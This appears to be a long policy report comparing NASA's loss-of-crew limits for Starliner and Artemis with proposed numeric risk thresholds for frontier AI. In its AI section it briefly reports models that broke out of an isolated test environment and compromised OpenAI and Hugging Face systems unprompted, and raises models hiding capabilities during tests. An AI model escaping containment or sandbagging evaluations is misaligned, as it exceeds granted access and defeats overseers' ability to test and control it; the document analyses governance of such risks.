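The flight is much stronger evidence about the risk of losing the mission. NASA's limit for that risk, which includes stranding a crew, was 1 in 55. A spacecraft that just met the limit would have less than a 2% chance of failing this way on its first crewed flight. Suppose someone had been 90% sure that Starliner's risk was exactly 1 in 55 and had given a 10% chance that it was 1 in 5. After this flight, their confidence in the 1 in 55 figure should have fallen to 45%. NASA wrote the limit for regular missions, and test flights are more likely to go wrong, so the real drop should be somewhat smaller.

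A high risk of losing control also makes it harder to believe that the crew's overall risk is low. If Starliner lost control like this on 1 flight in 10, the crew would have to survive more than 96% of those emergencies for the total risk of losing them to be 1 in 295, even if nothing else could kill them. Such a high survival rate is possible, because controllers did recover the thrusters, but Isaacman said the outcome could have been very different if they had not.

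Starliner's loss-of-crew estimate had been slightly better than Crew Dragon's, but by 2026 Isaacman was saying that Starliner's qualification problems made it "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles".

The loss-of-crew requirement improved Starliner's debris shielding, but the investigation shows that a spacecraft can meet the requirement in analysis while its thrusters operate outside their qualified range.

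### Flying next without a crew

Boeing did not contest the investigation's findings. It said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight, and that it remained committed to NASA's plan for two crew providers.

Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and implemented the appropriate recommendations. These conditions do not include a loss-of-crew probability.

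The next mission, Starliner-1, will carry cargo but no crew. NASA had hoped to launch it in April 2026, but by October the date had moved to January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). The flight will test changes Boeing has made to control heat in the service module. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that a redesign of the thruster valves and new thrusters for the crew capsule will follow that flight.

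Unless NASA adds another uncrewed mission, the astronauts on Starliner-2, planned for 2028, will be the first to depend on those parts in space. Boeing can qualify the parts on the ground first, but the investigators recommended that ground tests match flight conditions more closely than past ones did.

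## Artemis and the number NASA would not give

Three weeks after NASA released its report on Starliner, reporters asked how likely the astronauts on Artemis II, the agency's next crewed mission, were to die. Officials declined to give a number. The ten-day mission would fly around the Moon without landing. It would be the second flight of the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's Moon rocket, and the first crewed flight of the Orion capsule.

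### The briefing of 12 March 2026

Just after NASA's flight readiness review for Artemis 2, Lori Glaze, the acting head of the directorate that runs Artemis, said of the mission's risk, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said NASA had "pursued" estimates for loss of mission and loss of crew, but he was not sure "we understand what they mean".

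They gave three reasons for their caution. SLS had flown only once, without a crew, in 2022. More than three years had passed since that flight, and Honeycutt did not think a programme that launched so rarely could expect to be as reliable as one that launched regularly. He also distrusted the models. He said the models showed micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the biggest single risk in human spaceflight, yet the last two "bad events" had happened on the way up. He was apparently referring to Challenger and the foam strike on Columbia.

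It is unclear whether NASA had an overall risk estimate for the mission but distrusted it, or never settled on one. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II's Launch Around The Moon* (2026), analysts had assessed individual components and systems but had too little data to estimate the risk for the whole vehicle realistically. NASA's rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit call for a mean estimate of the risk of losing the crew, so some figure probably existed.

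The shortage of flights is the weakest of the three reasons. NASA published a risk of 1 in 125 for Artemis I before SLS had ever flown. The flight carried no crew, so that figure cannot have been the chance of killing someone on it, but it shows NASA could produce a mission-level estimate without a flight record.

Having people on board seems to have mattered more. According to a rough transcript by the journalist Keith Cowing, Honeycutt said at the briefing that nobody had asked him this question before Artemis I, and that he understood why people were asking now. A reader posted the transcript beneath Zimmerman (2026), *A day-by-day description of the entire Artemis-2 manned mission*.

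His doubt about the models is a better reason, though debris is a poor example. The 2009 Shuttle assessment put the risk of losing a crew to orbital debris at 1 in 277. At that rate, the chance of flying 135 missions without such a loss is about 61%, so the lack of one is little evidence either way about the estimate. NASA had also reduced the hazards that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, so a different hazard should then rank highest. The Shuttle's early risk estimates, which were too low by a factor of 40 or more, would have been a better example.

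### Honeycutt's 1 in 50 and 1 in 2

Honeycutt did say that, historically, about half of new rockets had succeeded on their first flight, while a programme that launched regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II somewhere between the two, saying its risk was "probably not 1 in 50" and "probably not 1 in 2".

These are rough odds of a launch or mission going wrong, and most such failures need not kill anyone. If SLS failed on 1 launch in 50 and Orion's escape system saved the crew nine times in ten, the rate assumed for the invented capsule, rocket failures would kill a crew on 1 flight in 500. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, Honeycutt was clearly talking about the rocket.

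Other accounts were less careful. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* said that the mission's chance of going exactly to plan was only slightly better than a coin toss, then quoted Honeycutt as saying that NASA was in "a much better position than that". In Cowing's transcript, Honeycutt says at one point that the risk "is probably 1 in 2", the opposite of what Wall and KRDO quote, but he also asks reporters not to leave with that figure.

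### The case for publishing an estimate

The confusion is an argument for disclosure. Numbers still appeared in the news when NASA gave none, but reporters had to take them from a remark about new rockets, a limit for a different kind of mission and the guesses of outside critics. An official estimate with a range and a list of assumptions, like the one NASA released for the Shuttle in 2009, would have been imperfect but better than any of those.

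Publishing the estimate would also make NASA easier to hold to account. Under the agency's risk rules, the Administrator consents to the risk on the public's behalf, and the public can hardly judge that consent without knowing roughly how large the risk is. Analysts can compare a published estimate with what they learn later. People know how wrong the Shuttle's managers were because their figure of 1 in 100,000 is on record.

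The case against giving a number is that people remember it and forget the range. Even a wrong figure can also do political damage. The newsletter 1517 quotes John Young, the astronaut who commanded a Moon landing in 1972, on a formal analysis that put the chance of surviving future lunar missions as low as 20%. Young said George Low, NASA's deputy head, "never let anybody see those numbers", and he believed fear of losing a crew was the real reason NASA cancelled the last three landings.

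This is one man's recollection, and the analysis was probably far too pessimistic. If each crew had only a 20% chance of returning safely, the chance that both 1972 crews would do so, as they did, was 4%. But if Young was right about the cancellations, the number influenced the programme despite being secret. Secrecy kept the estimate from outsiders who might have found the mistakes in it.

### Limits for the Moon landings

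Two days before the briefing, NASA's Inspector General had published an audit of the lunar landers (IG-26-004). It gives NASA's loss-of-crew thresholds as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. Subtracting one from the other leaves the rest of the journey with:

1/30 − 1/40 = 1/120

The lunar part of the mission is therefore allowed three-quarters of the permitted risk. The remaining risk is close to the 1 in 125 that NASA gave for Artemis I, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

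The Inspector General's 1-in-30 figure is one of two thresholds that limit the risk of losing the crew of a landing mission. SpacePolicyOnline correctly reported them as thresholds, but Wall mistakenly wrote that the Inspector General had "estimated" a 1-in-30 risk. Wall was also mistaken in writing that Honeycutt's range was consistent with that figure, because Honeycutt was guessing how often a new rocket fails. Artemis II did not land, so neither threshold describes the danger its crew faced.

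The audit's comparisons with other programmes add to the confusion, because they mix several kinds of number.

| Programme | Figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis landing, whole mission | 1 in 30 | A limit |
| Commercial Crew, 210 days | 1 in 200 | A limit from the programme's requirements document; the contracts say 1 in 270 |
| Shuttle, as its managers saw it | 1 in 100 | A belief at the time |
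| Shuttle, early flights | 1 in 10 | A later reconstruction |
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Apparently a retrospective judgement |

The Apollo figure is compatible with the record. Nine crews flew to the Moon, and if each had a 1 in 10 chance of being lost, the chance of all nine surviving was about 39%.

Only the first two rows compare equivalent figures. NASA will tolerate nearly seven times as much risk on a lunar landing as the Commercial Crew requirements document allows, and five times as much as its 1 in 150 threshold allows for station missions.

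### Why the Moon gets a looser limit

A landing is more dangerous partly because nobody can rescue the crew. Gizmodo quotes the audit's conclusion that "the crew will be lost" if the lander breaks down on the surface or cannot dock with the ship in lunar orbit. NASA considered a rescue capability for the early landings but "ruled out" providing one, according to Flying's *Watchdog*.

At the space station, a fault that strands the crew on 1 mission in 100 adds about 1 in 5,000 to the risk of losing them, because another capsule can almost always collect them. On the Moon, where no rescue is available, the same fault adds the full 1 in 100, which is 40% of the risk the 1 in 40 threshold allows. A landing crew also lacks the protection of the free-return trajectory that Artemis II flew, a path that would bring Orion back to Earth even if its engines did not perform as planned.

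Whether NASA should accept the extra danger depends on what a landing is worth, which is why Everett and colleagues favored setting limits mission by mission. If no lander can achieve 1 in 150 at an acceptable cost, insisting on that limit would mean not going. Someone who thinks a landing is worth little more than another station visit should find a 1 in 30 risk too high, even if the engineering is sound.

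The risk also accumulates over multiple missions. NASA hopes to land twice in 2028, and if the risk of each mission were exactly at the limit, the chance of losing at least one crew would be 6.6%. Over ten such landings, it would be 29%.

The evidence for the landers' calculated risk will have gaps, in addition to the disputes over the elevator and manual control. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the uncrewed demonstration flights need not carry life-support equipment or airlocks. Lunar dust clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo, and flying without this equipment gives up a chance to learn how well it handles dust. The test landers will also weigh less than the ones that carry crew and need fewer refuelling flights. NASA officials told the auditors that they left out life support after carefully weighing risk, cost and schedule. NASA agreed to update its analyses of how a crew might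 survive after an accident that does not kill them immediately.

### The damaged heat shield

When Artemis II launched, the best-known danger to its crew was the Orion capsule's heat shield. The shield is 5 metres across and made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but workers packed it into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells. NASA flew a honeycomb shield on an Orion test in 2014, found cracks along its seams, and switched to blocks, which were easier to make.

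The block design first flew on Artemis I. The heat shield was supposed to wear away evenly, but pieces broke off in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were over 2.5 cm deep, in blocks about 3.8 cm thick. Almost a year and a half after the flight, NASA OIG (2024) published close-up photographs of the damage and listed it among problems that "pose significant risks to the safety of the crew."

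A crew on Artemis I would have survived. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that the structure beneath the Avcoat reached 71°C, well below its limit of 260°C. But NASA's models had not predicted the damage to the heat shield, so Feynman's objection to the safety factor claimed for the Shuttle's O-rings applies to this margin too.

Engineers eventually traced the problem to trapped gas. Orion returned by skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. Gas formed inside the hot Avcoat and could not escape, so pressure built up and cracked it. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that about 6% of the shield happened to be permeable, and that part did not crack. The Artemis II shield, which technicians had installed before Artemis I flew, had no permeable areas.

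NASA considered keeping Artemis II in Earth orbit, sending another uncrewed capsule around the Moon, or using the Orion meant for Artemis III, which would have permeable Avcoat. Amit Kshatriya told Berger that swapping the capsules would have required too many modifications, partly because only the Artemis III capsule had a docking system, and that NASA would have learned less. The agency also argued that a new manufacturing process had its own uncertainty.

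In December 2024, NASA decided to keep preparing the rocket and fly the existing heat shield on a different path. Orion would rise less after its first dip and then descend more steeply. This would cut the time under heavy heating from 14 minutes to 8, but the shield would get slightly hotter for a couple of minutes.

### The objections and the January review

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields for decades, called the plan "crazy". He objected to the Crack Indication Tool, a program NASA used to predict cracking. It could estimate when a crack would start but not how it would grow, and crack growth makes pieces fall off. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, with a background in materials science, accepted that limitation and was reassured because the tool's predictions matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that had cracked the shield on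 Artemis I. That is reasonable evidence, though engineers had studied the Artemis I damage before they used the tool to explain it.

Ed Pope, a heat-shield specialist who was not part of the investigation, told Scientific American (*NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*) that the risk of a heat-shield failure was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. This was a personal judgement without a published model behind it, but NASA had offered no figure to compare it with.

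On 8 January 2026, three weeks after becoming Administrator, Jared Isaacman hosted Camarda, Olivas and two reporters at a meeting of more than three hours, where NASA engineers presented data they had not made public. An independent team had reviewed the investigation in 2024, but NASA heavily redacted the team's report before releasing it, which made critics more suspicious.

Isaacman said at the start that he had already accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting was more useful as a test of whether the evidence could persuade a qualified doubter than as a test of that decision. Olivas had followed the investigation closely but still said, a few weeks before the meeting, that he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. After the meeting, he said he would fly on it. Camarda thanked NASA for the hearing but still opposed flying what he called the worst version of the shield.

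The most persuasive part of NASA's case was a set of tests that did not depend on predicting cracks. In these tests, which engineers called "what if we're wrong" tests, they assumed that large sections of Avcoat were missing and exposed the composite base underneath to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. They concluded that the capsule would hold together and float after landing.

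This gave the crew a second barrier. If Pope meant that the Avcoat would fail, and the structure beneath it would then protect the crew nine times in ten, his range for losing the crew would become 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and NASA never designed that structure as a backup. Steve Scotti, a NASA engineer who advised the investigation, expected the crew to be safe but told Wattles that the danger was "not low risk, it's a moderate risk".

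NASA's public case for flying contained test results, a diagnosis, a changed flight path and the agreement of most of the experts who had studied the data, but no probability. The managers decided unanimously to launch.

### What the safe return showed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. On 15 October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. Engineers counted nine places where char had broken away, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). *Raumfahrt* reports that Paul Hill of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviewed the findings that month, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying".

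The crew's survival is very weak evidence that the decision was right. They had an 80% chance of returning safely if the risk was 1 in 5, the top of Pope's range, and a 98% chance if it was 1 in 50, the bottom. Someone who had thought those two risks equally likely should have lowered their confidence in the higher one only from 50% to 45% after the crew returned. Camarda himself had expected a safe return.

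The condition of the shield is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that he expected some char loss but far less than before. The number of damaged places then fell by about 90%. The shield was also less permeable than its predecessor, so if trapped gas was the cause, it should have suffered more damage than its predecessor on the old path. The result strongly supports NASA's diagnosis and suggests that Pope's higher figures were too pessimistic for this flight, although engineers were still taking samples and X-raying the blocks to find out how the material had behaved inside.

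NASA had none of that evidence when it decided to put people on board. Camarda had wanted an uncrewed flight to test the new path first, which would have produced the same count of damaged places without risking four lives. It would also have cost a great deal and delayed the programme, perhaps by years. Whether NASA chose well depends on how much that delay mattered and how far the ground tests justified its confidence, not on how the flight ended.

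Camarda most feared that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas, who disagreed with him about the launch, shared the worry: "Sometimes we get lucky." Mistry, an intern at the Johnson Space Center, similarly warns about Artemis in the NASA paper *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight* that organisations come to believe their assumptions are more proven than they are. The heat-shield engineers at least found a cause, changed the conditions and tested what would happen if they were mistaken.

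A safe return can also hide problems in other systems. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that the crew received a warning of a possible cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The pilot, Victor Glover, recalled that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything. The warning was unrelated to the heat shield, which had dominated the public argument about risk for months.

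The result is also weaker evidence about later missions than it might seem, because NASA is changing the shield again. From Artemis III onwards, Orion will use more permeable Avcoat, which should remove the cause of the cracking. But Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there carries only about half as much energy per kilogram as one returning from the Moon. Unless NASA adds an uncrewed test, the new material will first face the full heat of a lunar return on Artemis IV, with a crew aboard.

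## Numeric risk limits for advanced AI as targets or as gates

NASA's managers hesitated to give a numeric estimate of the risk of Artemis II, partly because its rocket had flown only once. Companies that build advanced AI have even less evidence to base an estimate on. Each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, and the disasters that most worry safety researchers have not happened. The companies still have to decide which models to train and release, and with each decision they accept some risk on behalf of people outside the company.

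*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether companies and regulators should set a limit on that risk, and compares such a limit with two other kinds. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models.

| Limit | What it measures | What they would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing power used in training | Picking out models that need closer scrutiny |
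| Capability threshold | What the model can do, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon | Triggering safety measures, including a pause |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to set capability thresholds, and informing decisions directly |

Only the risk threshold resembles a loss-of-crew limit. One example is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The example leaves X and Y unspecified.

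They would mainly use such a rule to work out where capability thresholds should go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator lets a new model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts assume that ten groups attempt an attack each year and that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success by 2 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model would add:

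10 × 0.0002 = 0.002

That risk is 20 times the limit, so the company would need safeguards that block 95% of the help. This gives it a capability threshold (a model that can give this much help) and a matching safeguard requirement. Its engineers can test for both without calculating the risk again.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would give the thresholds more weight if the estimates improved. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

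### Where probabilities appear in current rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. In Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. This has the form of a gate, but each developer writes its own criteria, and the commitment contains no probability. NASA, by contrast, held both Commercial Crew companies to the same loss-of-crew requirement of 1 in 270.

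Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company defined acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. Nvidia's scoring system included likelihood, and Cohere rated likelihoods from low to very high, but neither company used these to set a risk limit.

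Some companies did put numbers on severity. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack. A risk limit also needs a maximum probability, which these thresholds lack. NASA's requirement defines loss of crew and limits its probability to 1 in 270.

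In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI goes further and estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from people losing control of a model. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without more safeguards. But the rules for accepting risk don't specify an acceptable probability of harm. Staff place each model in a capability tier and make an overall judgement from tests and expert advice. They also allow a safety margin. For instance, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

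OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers can check this response time with a stopwatch, but it does not set a limit on the chance of harm.

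OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those in NASA's handbooks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives initial guidelines and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

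Researchers outside the companies have gone further in using probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites several attempts from 2025 to tie capability thresholds to quantitative risk tiers and modelled scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues still list how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem.

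| Source | Probability of harm | What limits the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Central to the proposal, with no value given | Mainly capability thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | None | Criteria that each developer writes |
| Twelve frameworks in 2025 | None in any limit | Mostly capability levels and descriptions of harm |
| OpenAI's 2026 governance framework | Estimated for three kinds of risk | "Acceptable levels", judged overall |

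### What carries over from spaceflight

Koessler and colleagues mention the space industry only briefly, so the comparison with NASA's loss-of-crew limits is this report's inference, except where it names an AI source.

An AI risk estimate, like a PRA, covers only the scenarios somebody has listed. Stelling and colleagues found that no company committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. An estimate that covered only criminals misusing a released model would have missed this incident, because it happened during a test meant to detect danger.

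NASA's specialists could use past rockets to estimate how much risk their models left out, but the total risk still ranged from one to ten times the known risk. AI has no comparable set of finished programmes, so any such multiplier would be close to a guess.

The choice of risk model also affects the answer, as it did with orbital debris. If analysts assumed that 30 groups attempt a biological attack each year instead of 10, the company in the example would have to block 98.3% of the help instead of 95%, even if its AI model stayed the same. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold much of the relevant intelligence about attackers, while companies know more about what their models can do.

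They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, which makes it harder for one person to steer the overall estimate. But small errors multiply. If five assessors each give half the correct figure, the result is 32 times too low. The assessors also have to account for dependence between steps, since a group that manages one difficult step is more likely to manage the next, just as one valve sticking makes a second more likely to stick if they share a cause.

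The choice of baseline is another assumption. Developers often measure "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to the risk that already exists, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If a limit lets each new model add up to 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the model before it, 30 models released in a year could each pass while the total rose by 0.3 percentage points. Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of accumulation as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic.

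A single stated method is therefore at least as important for AI as it was for Commercial Crew, where four NASA offices each planned a different test. An AI limit would need to specify the baseline, the scenarios, the period it covers and whether it applies before release.

Requiring a named person to sign is probably the easiest NASA practice to copy, because it doesn't depend on a good risk estimate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. NASA's rules would require one named individual to sign. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and that only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in detail.

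### Where the comparison breaks down

Astronauts know they are taking a risk, and their representatives formally consent to it. Most people whom an AI disaster could harm have not consented to the risk. A limit of 1 in 270 is therefore a poor model for AI, and the limits that protect bystanders are a better one. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators cap an individual's risk of death from an activity at one in a million per year.

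Even that limit may be too loose for a technology that could affect everyone. If all eight billion people faced a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, an average of about 8,000 would die each year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies would also meet the limit, because each person's risk would be the same as with 8,000 separate deaths. Regulators often add separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but these vary by industry and country. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

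A spacecraft accident can kill only a limited number of people, but for AI the largest possible losses can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of causing one that kills a billion. The expected number of deaths is one from the smaller accident and 1,000 from the larger. Nearly all of the expected harm then comes from the larger accident, which has less evidence behind it.

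Stelling and colleagues add that some AI harms could be irreversible, which would leave no opportunity to learn from them. By contrast, NASA redesigned the Shuttle's booster joints after Challenger and flew again.

Testers can count failures of an AI model's safeguards much as engineers count how often a valve sticks. If 299 attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help all failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that such attempts work no more than 1 time in 100. AI developers can run these tests far more cheaply than NASA can fly a capsule. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also look for weak points and tell each other what works.

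Unlike a valve, a model might also hide its capabilities during tests, a danger that Stelling and colleagues raise. OpenAI treats the capabilities a model shows in a one-off test as a minimum, because better techniques may draw out more.

The last difference is who judges the risk. On Commercial Crew, NASA checked capsules that companies had built, whereas an AI developer may estimate the risk of its own model, set the limit and profit from the release. The developer's position is closer to NASA's on the Shuttle. NASA managed and flew the Shuttle itself, and its managers claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000.

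Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. The evidence about its internal checks is more mixed. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company disputes.

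### The case for targets

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The temptation is strongest when the estimate alone determines whether a model can go ahead. In the biological example, if the company assumed five groups of attackers instead of ten, it would have to block 90% of the help instead of 95%. Nobody could easily prove that five was wrong, and the calculation would make a convenient choice look scientific.

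Both of NASA's Commercial Crew estimates ended up just inside the limit. This is consistent with this worry but does not confirm it, since bias is only one possible reason for the result.

The stronger argument is that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to support a strict limit. Koessler and colleagues cite the scarcity of past incidents, the difficulty of predicting rare events and how poorly people understand why AI systems fail. If the true risk could easily be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, a strict limit would stop some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. Stopping a safe model also deprives people of whatever it would have done for medicine or science.

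A target avoids many of the problems of a gate while keeping some of the benefits. The loss-of-crew requirement led both Commercial Crew companies to add debris shielding, and an AI target could similarly direct effort to the largest known dangers. If a company's analysts found that cyberattacks added ten times as much expected harm as biological attacks, the company might move safety staff to cybersecurity. Koessler and colleagues note, however, that risk estimates can guide such choices even without a limit.

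This argument works better for spaceflight than for AI. Boeing and SpaceX had a financial reason to satisfy NASA, but an AI company that misses a target it set for itself may lose nothing.

### The case for gates

Koessler and colleagues also present part of the opposing case. A company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. The limit also ensures that somebody acts on the risk estimate. They acknowledge that it increases the temptation to adjust the estimate, so a gate may move motivated reasoning from the decision to the estimate instead of removing it.

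Competition weakens targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. A rival that accepted more risk could spend that computing power on a better product. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that in 2025, Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection, and that OpenAI had a comparable clause.

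ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI itself makes the competition argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. The company proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. It left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

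Companies sometimes stop work without a numeric gate. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. This is evidence that voluntary restraint can work, but the pause came after the escape, and a gate is supposed to stop work before such an incident.

Defenders of gates can also partly answer the objection about immature estimates. A gate can block a model that exceeds the limit without approving every model that meets it. NASA's early estimates of Shuttle risk left out real dangers and were far too low. If AI estimates also tend to be too low, a high one is a better reason to stop than a low one is to continue. But they could instead be too high. The lunar analysis that John Young recalled was probably much too pessimistic, and experts asked to imagine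 an AI disaster could make the same mistake.

Gates do not have to use probabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, the same condition applies during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. The threshold evidently affected what the company did without anyone having to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

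However, OpenAI decides both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also change the rules, and Constantin reports that it began rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical level. The new rules may well be stricter, but a limit that a company can change as its model approaches it is weaker than one in a contract. When NASA relaxed the limit in its own requirements document to 1 in 200, Boeing and SpaceX still had to meet the 1 in 270 in their contracts.

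The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The weakness of current risk estimates is a good reason not to let a calculated probability decide whether to release a model, but it is little reason to reject a gate based on tests of capabilities and safeguards. Competition is a good reason for a rule that binds every developer, but that rule doesn't have to set a probability limit. OpenAI has itself called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities.

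### A limit that triggers a review

A probability could still have consequences without settling the decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the decision. The company might also have to run more detailed tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

NASA's record suggests adding a signed public explanation, much like the signed account a member of its safety panel wanted in 2017 for any loss-of-crew shortfall. The agency's 2011 threshold also led to a review of whether to end the programme.

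For the invented AI model, the process might work like this:

1. Before testing begins, the developer and the regulator publish the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and the method for calculating the risk, including the baseline and the scenarios.
2. The developer estimates the added risk at 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times the limit.
3. The release waits while outside assessors repeat the calculation and test the safeguards.
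4. The developer either improves the safeguards or has a named executive sign a public statement. The statement gives the estimate and its range, the reasons for going ahead, the assessors' objections and what would lead the company to withdraw the model.

OpenAI's governance framework already provides for a written justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Under the review, that justification would also be published, attributed to a named person and checked by someone outside the company.

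This design gives a company less reason to adjust its estimate than a strict gate would, because exceeding the limit leads to a delay and some embarrassment rather than a ban. It is also easier to enforce. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It would be much easier for a court to determine whether a review took place and who signed the statement than to decide whether a company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

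A public explanation would also show outsiders where to direct their criticism. When Michael Griffin stated his reasons for launching STS-121, for example, doubters could see which safeguards to challenge.

The most serious weakness is that a low estimate never triggers the review. Starliner's loss-of-crew estimate of 1 in 295 would have passed, even though its thrusters were operating outside their qualified range. The review should therefore also start, regardless of the estimate, when a model escapes its test environment, when it reaches a new capability tier, or when qualified assessors disagree widely about its risk.

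If most new models exceeded the limit, reviews could become a formality, and executives might sign statements without much thought. Koessler and colleagues describe a possible remedy in setting more than one threshold. For example, a developer might need a review if the estimated risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 and have to stop if it exceeded 1 in 1,000. An estimate would then have to be more than ten times too high to stop a model that was within the lower limit. This leaves some room for bad estimates, although a factor of ten may not be enough for AI.

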